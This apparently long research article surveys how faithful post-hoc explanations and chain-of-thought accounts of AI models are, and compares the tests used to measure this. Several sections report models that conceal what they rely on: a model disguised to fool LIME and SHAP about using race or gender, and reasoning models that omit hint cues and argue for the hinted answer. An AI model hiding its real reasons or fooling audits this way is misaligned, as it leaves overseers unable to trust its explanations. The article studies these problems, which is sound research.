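# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations of AI models, and how selecting or editing them changes it

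## What post-hoc explanations are and what it means for one to be faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output, produced after the output by a separate method or by the model itself. It may be a ranking of input features, a highlighted passage, a sentence in plain English or a description of activity inside the model. It is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what led the model to that output. Modern models compute their outputs in too many arithmetic steps for anyone to read directly, but doctors, lenders, judges and engineers have to act on the results. Before they see an explanation, a person or program has usually chosen it from several, shortened it or reworded it, and any of these steps can change how faithful it is.

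Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone above 30%. The model estimates one applicant's risk at 45%, so the lender refuses the loan. An analyst could explain the refusal by attributing 20 percentage points of the risk to missed payments and 15 to high card debt. The analyst could instead highlight a passage of the application, "I missed two payments last spring". Or a language model could write to the applicant, "We declined your application because of your recent payment history."

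United States lending law addresses which of these is acceptable. Lenders must send refused applicants a notice of the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons with a measure closely related to the two numbers above.

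### The kinds of explanation

Those numbers are a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's influence on the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which probes the model around a single case. For a text, LIME deletes words at random to make many variants, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear formula with a capped number of words, counting variants close to the original more heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, so they asked only that the formula match the model near the case being explained.

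*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide the difference between a base value and the model's actual output among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Suppose the lender's model uses only two features, missed payments and high debt. It gives 10% to an applicant with neither, 25% to one with only missed payments, 20% to one with only high debt, and 45% to one with both.

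| Order of adding | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 10 to 25: 15 points | 25 to 45: 20 points |
| High debt first | 20 to 45: 25 points | 10 to 20: 10 points |
| Average | 20 points | 15 points |

The two averages add up to 35 points, the whole gap between 10% and 45%. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up feature effects, only this division has all three of these properties: the values sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

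However, the proof takes the four percentages as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it leaves open how to value a set of features when the others are missing. The table above replaces missing features with those of an applicant with a clean record, whereas Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output. If half of all applicants had missed payments and half, independently, had high debt, that average would be 25%, and the attributions for the same refusal would be 11.25 and 8.75 points. Both pairs of attributions are valid, but the first compares this applicant with one who has a clean record, and the second compares them with applicants on average. For refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with someone who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short.

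A rationale is a part of the input that a method identifies as the basis of the output, like the highlighted sentence in the loan application. An analyst can get one from a feature attribution by keeping the highest-scoring words, but isolated words are not always useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the useful highlight is a pair of phrases, "the most populous county in the USA" in one part of the input and "Los Angeles County" in another.

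Engineers can also build the rationale into the model, so that one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. We then know for certain which words the prediction used, but the rationale can still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) showed that the selecting component can determine the answer itself and signal it through the positions of the words it selects, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one verdict and the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg gave a classifier only the positions of the highlighted words in film reviews, not the words themselves. For one such model, the classifier still predicted the verdict 69% of the time, against 50% by chance.

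A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Sun distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. In a system that predicts first, the explanation comes too late to have influenced the answer, and nothing in the procedure requires its wording to reflect the computation that produced the answer.

For the remaining kind of explanation, researchers try to describe what a model's activations represent. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position in the text. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) warn that a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes. They cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words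 even though the task made both irrelevant. An accurate description of an activation may therefore explain nothing about the model's output.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked the audience how they would decide the case and presented their answer as the model's reasoning, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

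Real cases fall in between, and it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking explanation reflects the model or a fault in the explanation method. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group, so the classifier could easily have learned to rely on it. The explanation was therefore very likely faithful, even though it looked implausible.

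Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

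They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs than to give a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails.

### Behaviour and computation

An explanation can be faithful to a model's behaviour or to how the model computes its outputs. The lender's model, for example, could be built in two ways. One version stores a table with four entries, 10, 25, 20 and 45, and looks up the right one. The other starts at 10, adds 15 for missed payments and 10 for high debt, and adds a further 10 when both are present. Both give the same output for every possible applicant, so SHAP assigns 20 and 15 points in both cases, and those values are equally faithful to the behaviour of each. But the sentence "the model added a surcharge for the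 combination" describes the computation, and it is true only of the second version.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption and give a convincing counterexample, in which different sorting algorithms return identical lists by entirely different procedures.

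Something similar happens in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found some features that did ordinary addition and others that worked like a lookup table, for sums of something near 36 and something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That procedure gives the right total but leaves out the lookup.

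How much an explanation needs to capture depends on the reader. A refused applicant mostly wants to know what would have changed the decision, and an account of the model's behaviour is enough for that. An engineer worried about unfamiliar inputs needs more, because two models that agree on every input tried so far may differ on the next one. Definitions of faithfulness in the literature divide along the same lines. Shanklin and colleagues judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify the causally important factors in the computation and correctly describe how they relate, though it need not list every step.

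Even when we judge faithfulness by the model's behaviour, we have to decide what the explanation means. Shanklin and colleagues note that a rationale can mean that the output depends on the highlighted features, or that those features suffice for it. In the loan case, the refusal depended on the missed payments, because without them the risk falls to 20% and the lender approves. But they did not suffice for a refusal, because with the missed payments alone the risk is 25% and the lender also approves, so highlighting them is faithful only in the first sense.

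### Where chain of thought fits

A chain of thought is not strictly post-hoc, because a language model writes this reasoning text before its answer, and the answer may depend on it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes the reasoning as helping the model plan and recover from ambiguity. Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *Thinking*, states that the model uses this text to produce its final answer.

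Some steps in a chain of thought affect the final answer more than others. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off after each step, had the model finish them many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misread the setup and would check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote, in much the same tone, that the error might lie in the coordinates of one point. That step exposed a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the important steps by reading the text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

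A chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces a model's answer, or it can rationalise an answer the model had already reached, a distinction that *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes. Even a chain of thought that influences the answer can omit a cue in the prompt that also changed the answer, so *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) treats influence and faithfulness as separate measurements.

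Chain of thought counts as a post-hoc explanation once someone uses it as one. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 217 relied on the text as an account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI. The text users see is also often written after the reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. Users get a summary that a different model writes or, by default on many Claude models, nothing. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same policy of showing only summaries for o3 and o4-mini, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries available on request. Such a summary cannot have produced the answer, although the original reasoning may have. Developers can also reward a model during training for reasoning that graders like, which pushes the text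 toward being a good explanation whether or not it is faithful.

### From the first explanation to the one people read

An explanation typically starts as something long or technical, such as a table of attributions, a set of sampled self-explanations or several pages of reasoning. Someone then chooses which explanation, or which model's explanation, to report. Editing may then shorten the explanation, reword it or turn numbers into prose. The distortion of a selection or edit is the change in faithfulness it causes.

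Selecting which reasons to report can distort an explanation even when all its original numbers are correct. Shanklin and colleagues give a credit example in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

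An omission is a factor that drove the output but is missing from the explanation. A short explanation has to leave some factors out, but an omission does harm when the missing factor would have changed what the reader concluded or did. The American rule on credit refusal notices lets lenders leave out lesser reasons, but not any of the principal ones.

An addition cites something that played no part in the decision. The language model in the loan case would have made a believable addition if it had written that the applicant's income was unstable, when the lender's model never received the income.

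A reversal includes the right factor but gives it the wrong direction. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that diagnoses a patient with flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If an editor rewrote this as "flu, because of sneezing, headache and no fatigue", the explanation would wrongly present the absence of fatigue as evidence for flu.

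## Testing explanations that score or highlight parts of the input

To test a feature attribution or a rationale, researchers usually change the input and measure how the model's output responds. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that drove a loan refusal, removing those features should lower the applicant's estimated risk, and keeping only those features should preserve most of it. Researchers can turn this idea into a score in many ways, and different scores often rank the same two explanations differently for faithfulness.

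Many researchers run no such test. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, cite a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence. Rawal and colleagues also applied four popular methods to a single diabetes prediction by one neural network. LIME's explanation had the patient's body mass index counting towards diabetes, while SHAP's had it counting against. At most one can be right about the direction, unless the two methods define direction differently.

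### Three scores for one loan application

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Both scores test a rationale, R. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output we want to explain.

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, which means that the output depended on it, and low sufficiency, which means that it nearly reproduces the output by itself. To apply either score to a feature attribution, testers treat its few highest-scoring features as the rationale.

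*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced infidelity, a measure that tests the numbers in an attribution directly. The tester draws a perturbation I, which lists how much to subtract from each feature, and compares the drop in the model's output that the attribution predicts with the actual drop.

Infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and φ·I is the sum of the products of each attribution and the amount subtracted from its feature. Lower infidelity is better.

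Suppose the lender's model from the previous section also uses a recent job change, which always adds 22 percentage points to the risk. As before, everyone starts at 10%, missed payments add 15 points, high debt adds 10, and having both adds a further 10. An applicant with all three features has a risk of 67%. SHAP values split the joint 10 points equally, giving 20 for missed payments, 15 for debt and 22 for the job change. Removing one feature at a time and recording the drop in risk gives 25, 20 and 22. The most important feature is the job change according to SHAP, and missed payments according to one-at-a-time removal.

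| Test | SHAP values | One-at-a-time removal | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 67 − 45 = 22 | 67 − 42 = 25 | Removal |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 67 − 32 = 35 | 67 − 25 = 42 | SHAP |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | (5² + 5² + 0²) / 3 = 16.7 | 0 | Removal |
| Infidelity, removing all three together | (57 − 57)² = 0 | (67 − 57)² = 100 | SHAP |

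The interaction between missed payments and debt causes the disagreement. The comprehensiveness test removes missed payments while the debt is still present, so the joint 10 points are lost and credited to missed payments. The sufficiency test keeps missed payments without the debt, so the joint effect never arises.

Infidelity leads to opposite conclusions depending on which perturbations the tester draws. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each under its own choice of perturbation, so choosing the perturbations may also determine which method scores best. The problem also arises without a contrived pair of explanations. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and three explanations of one output, and each explanation ranked first on a different one of these three tests.

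### Inputs the model never saw

Removing features was harmless in the loan example, because an applicant without missed payments is an ordinary applicant. But a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, or a sentence with half its words missing, is unlike anything in a typical model's training data. The model's output on such an input may be weak evidence of how it treats normal ones.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered photographs being unlike those the model was trained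 on, not from the loss of information.

Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds on this result. The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new models on the altered images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method is at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information, and deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative ones.

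In ROAR tests on real photographs, three common methods did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. The first, the plain gradient, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up such measurements along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals while computing the gradient. Two variants that combine many noisy copies of an explanation, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random.

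ROAR has a serious weakness as a test of faithfulness because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model instead of the one we wanted to explain. If a lender's data recorded missed payments in two columns and the original model used only one, removing that column would barely reduce the retrained model's accuracy, since it could use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy is removed.

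Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different fault in ROAR. Its scores often improved when they processed finished explanations without using the model or the data, although such processing cannot add information about the model. This is apparently because the test favours blurry maps. The pattern held on three image datasets and in a related test called ROAD. Blurring a map is a form of editing, so anyone who used ROAR to measure distortion from editing could mistake blurring for a gain in faithfulness.

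Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. They argue that for a fixed model the cause of a drop is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. Their objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start its training. They give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, where a tester removes the word by substituting a blank placeholder that never appeared in training. Every explanation would then rest on the model's output for an input it had learned nothing about.

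I find this argument more convincing than the original, and it also suggests a remedy that keeps the test focused on a single model.

Hase and colleagues paired each batch of training examples with a copy that had 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, so that incomplete text would resemble the training data. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points.

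They also compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of normally trained models. Substituting a placeholder, or blocking the model's attention to the removed words, preserved accuracy best. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more. Averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it seems more natural.

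How a model was trained changed which explanation method scored better. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that almost always determine the model's prediction. For models trained normally, Anchors had the better sufficiency score, 11.9 against LIME's 20.0 (lower is better). For models that had also trained on incomplete text, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0. Some of this reversal may be genuine, since the extra training produces a different model with different reasons for its outputs. Still, a ranking obtained with inputs unfamiliar to a model may not hold once the model has trained on such inputs.

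Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the remedy into a language model from the start by training Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which a random share of the words was masked. Masked words are therefore normal input for this model, so a tester can mask a word to measure its influence. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

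Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of a stated set of changes, within some tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Masking during training guarantees only the second condition. In the loan example, every altered applicant was ordinary, yet removing features one at a time still overstated by 10 points the effect of removing all three.

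### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which shade each part of an image by its importance. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained models on shuffled labels, so that the models could only memorise their training images, and compared their maps with those of models trained on the correct labels.

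Plain gradients and GradCAM, which locates important regions using a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a GradCAM variant that uses it failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the maps retain features of the image. But the correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that was not apparent from looking at the maps.

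Later work has weakened these 2018 results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. It describes images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images because it highlighted the correct object for each trained model and gave a visibly different map for a model with random weights. Passing also doesn't show that a method explains anything, since a method that coloured each pixel with a code computed from the weights would pass easily.

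Researchers still use the check on new methods, and sometimes overinterpret the results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of an image classifier called HiT greatly changed its saliency maps. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but the paper takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

### Planting a shortcut

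Testers can come closer to knowing what an explanation should highlight by training a model to rely on a feature they have planted. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand X-rays were used to estimate bone age, and they added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

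To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images that the model placed in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images moved to the tagged class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for any of the planted signals. A faithful explanation of a tagged image should highlight the tag for the model that relies on it but not for the normal one.

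Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They treated scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
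| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag when the model used it. But it also highlighted the tag more than any other method when the model did not use it, which fits its earlier failure on the randomisation check. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the model that relied on the tag. These are additions, in the previous section's terms. No method reliably revealed the blurred-background shortcut.

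Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. After a warning about possible shortcuts, only one kind brought the median down to 2, and it required users to name the suspected shortcut in advance. This measures usefulness, not faithfulness, but it suggests that people who inspect explanations are likely to miss a shortcut they don't already suspect.

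The work above all concerned image classifiers from before 2022. A 2026 experiment applies the same idea to tables of data about people, and makes the test harder by using a model that conceals what it relies on.

### AXE

LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 how to build a model that relies on race or gender for real people but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. LIME or SHAP then reports that the harmless feature was important. Tests that rely on artificial inputs can be fooled in the same way.

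Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, recreated this attack in ten settings, using data on credit and criminal justice. For each model, they compared an explanation that correctly named race or gender with explanations that named a decoy. They scored these explanations with two existing tests, PGI and PGU, and one of their own, AXE. PGI measures how much the model's output changes when the tester randomly alters the features that an explanation calls important. PGU does the same for the features it calls unimportant.

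AXE ranked the correct explanation first in all 10 settings, PGI in 7 and PGU in 3. For a credit model that the attack had disguised to fool LIME, PGI scored the decoy higher than the correct explanation (0.148 versus 0.032), while AXE scored the correct explanation higher (1.00 versus 0.68).

AXE avoids the trick by using only real cases. For each case, it keeps the few features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. It then finds the real cases that are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original case. The score is the share of cases predicted correctly. For example, if an explanation attributes a refusal to missed payments, AXE checks whether the model also refused applicants with similar missed payments.

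Rawal and colleagues present AXE as a test that needs no ground truth, which here means an ideal explanation to compare others with. They have good reasons to avoid using one. For a model that adds up weighted features, some testers use the weights as the ideal explanation and check whether another explanation gives the features the same signs and order. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive numbers, the first larger, gets a perfect score. It would also get a perfect score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first. For images, the ideal explanation is often the region that a person would pick, so the test measures plausibility.

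The claim is true of using AXE, but the evidence that AXE works still came from models whose real basis Rawal and colleagues knew. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the output, and a feature can do that without influencing it. Suppose the lender's model ignores an applicant's credit rating, but the rating closely tracks missed payments. An explanation that named the rating would score almost as well as one that named missed payments. Altering the input would expose the difference, because changing the rating alone would not affect the output, but AXE does not use this kind of test.

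AXE ignores signs, so it cannot detect when they are reversed either. An explanation could present every reason for a refusal as a reason for approval and get the same score. AXE is a good defence against models that behave differently on artificial inputs, but a poor choice as the only test.

### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a test of this kind consists of three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published tests in this form, including these five.

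| Test | Comparison inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen perturbations of the input | The attribution predicts the size of the change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all sets the same size | Larger total attribution goes with a larger drop | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | A large drop | One comparison |
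| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | A small drop | One comparison |
| PGU | Features outside the top few disturbed at random | Little change in either direction | Average |

Small differences in these choices can affect the results. If we doubled all the one-at-a-time attributions in the loan example, faithfulness correlation would stay the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, but infidelity under single removals would rise from 0 to 503. The framework covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR and the randomisation check.

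Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but an attribution can be read in several ways. The numbers 20, 15 and 22 could predict what would happen if each feature changed, rank the features, or only identify the top one. Each reading needs a different test. On this view, two tests that disagree may both be accurate because they measure different things.

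A less charitable view is that some of the tests are bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote an assessment that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They reply that their rewritten versions reproduce each original test's rankings exactly, so the tests differ in what they measure, not in how accurately they measure it.

The loan example supports them, since every figure in it is exact and the tests still disagree. Comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know which single correction would lower the risk most, while sufficiency suits someone who wants to know which feature produces the highest risk by itself. Better measurement would not give these two questions the same answer.

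But the argument does not justify every test. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, and an attribution cannot reasonably be read as a claim about the random numbers used to start training. If such things change a test's score, the test is faulty whatever the explanation means. Shanklin and colleagues allow for errors of this kind. They also accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, could count as part of either the question or the measurement.

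Their view could also let a developer pick whichever test favours a preferred explanation, so Shanklin and colleagues ask testers to state their three choices and justify them by the explanation's purpose. However, they found that the purpose of a credit refusal notice did not determine how to treat features that act together. SHAP values and one-at-a-time removal differ on this same question in the loan example, so a tester there would have to report both results.

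## Testing the explanations language models give of their own answers

A self-explanation is prose, so a tester must decide what it implies about the model's behaviour before checking it, whereas a feature attribution consists of numbers that can be compared directly with changes in the model's output. Researchers mostly test self-explanations in one of two ways. In a hint test, they add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In a prediction test, they check whether reading the explanation helps an observer guess how the model will answer similar questions. They apply both tests to explanations written after the answer and to chains of thought. Models have generally done badly on hint tests and somewhat better on prediction tests.

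### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues used this test on chains of thought in 2023, and most later versions follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the professor.

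The acknowledgement rate is the share of the remaining explanations that mention the cue. The test's main advantage is that the tester knows one cause of the answer, which is rarely true of ordinary questions.

In 2025, Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Averaged over several kinds of cue, Claude mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying cues, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. When they omitted the cue, the models often wrote an argument for the hinted answer. These chains of thought were on average much longer than those that mentioned the cue, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief.

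In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. When given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them their reasoning was being monitored made almost no difference (21.8%).

These rates measure something different from Anthropic's, though the figures are similar, because Mehta left out step 3 and counted every trial. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and did not mention a tag recommending another option. Mehta counted this as a failure to acknowledge the cue, although the tag may have had no influence. Mehta's totals imply that models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the cue in 382 of the 3,819 trials in these two conditions, or 10%. Some of those may have been ordinary mistakes,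 but the main experiment had no trials without a cue to show how many.

When Mehta also told the models to check each question for hints and report any they found, the acknowledgement rate rose to 100%. But when given the same instruction with 220 questions that contained no hint, the models reported one 68.2% of the time. For example, when asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 suggested that the blue whale's fame might be a hint. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The conditions did not use matched questions, which may account for part of the difference.

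Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which would also match the sentence "I notice no hints", so both the 100% and the 68.2% may be too high. After each answer in the ordinary condition, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they answered yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out, but the question was leading, and models that report hints where there are none might well answer yes whatever they had noticed.

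A good hint test should therefore include cases in which the cue made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built one by sampling each model ten times with a cue and ten times without. They collected 150 cases in which the cue had changed the answer and 150 in which it had made little difference, and asked the model why it had answered as it did. They also trained the models to explain unusual behaviour found in other conversations. These are the results on general-knowledge questions:

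| Model | Cited the cue when it mattered | Cited the cue when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 70% | 29% |

Training made the smaller model cite the cue far more often, but it did so almost equally often whether or not the cue had affected its answer. A test that counted only acknowledgements would have shown a large improvement in faithfulness, even though the model had mostly gone from omitting cues that affected its answers to citing cues that didn't.

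### What counts as a mention

Testers also disagree about whether an explanation acknowledges a cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open models had switched to the hinted answer. A search for 38 text patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the cases. Adding a vote by three language models on the cases the search had missed raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

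The gap was much wider for cues that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The combined method of patterns and vote gave 97.3% for these, and Claude gave 53.9%, mainly because Claude did not count a passing mention. The method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the combined method and 74.8% by Claude's judgement. It scored 39% in Anthropic's test, but Anthropic also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

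How often models acknowledge a cue also depends on the kind of cue. On a single dataset, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found acknowledgement rates of 17–47% for cues that appealed to agreeableness and 1–3% for cues that presented the answer as leaked. An average over several kinds of cue depends heavily on the mix of cues, so rates from different studies are not comparable unless the studies use the same cues and judge acknowledgement the same way.

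### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly treats incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A language model computes with many parts at once, and a few paragraphs of text cannot describe everything they do. An explanation that leaves out the professor may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately.

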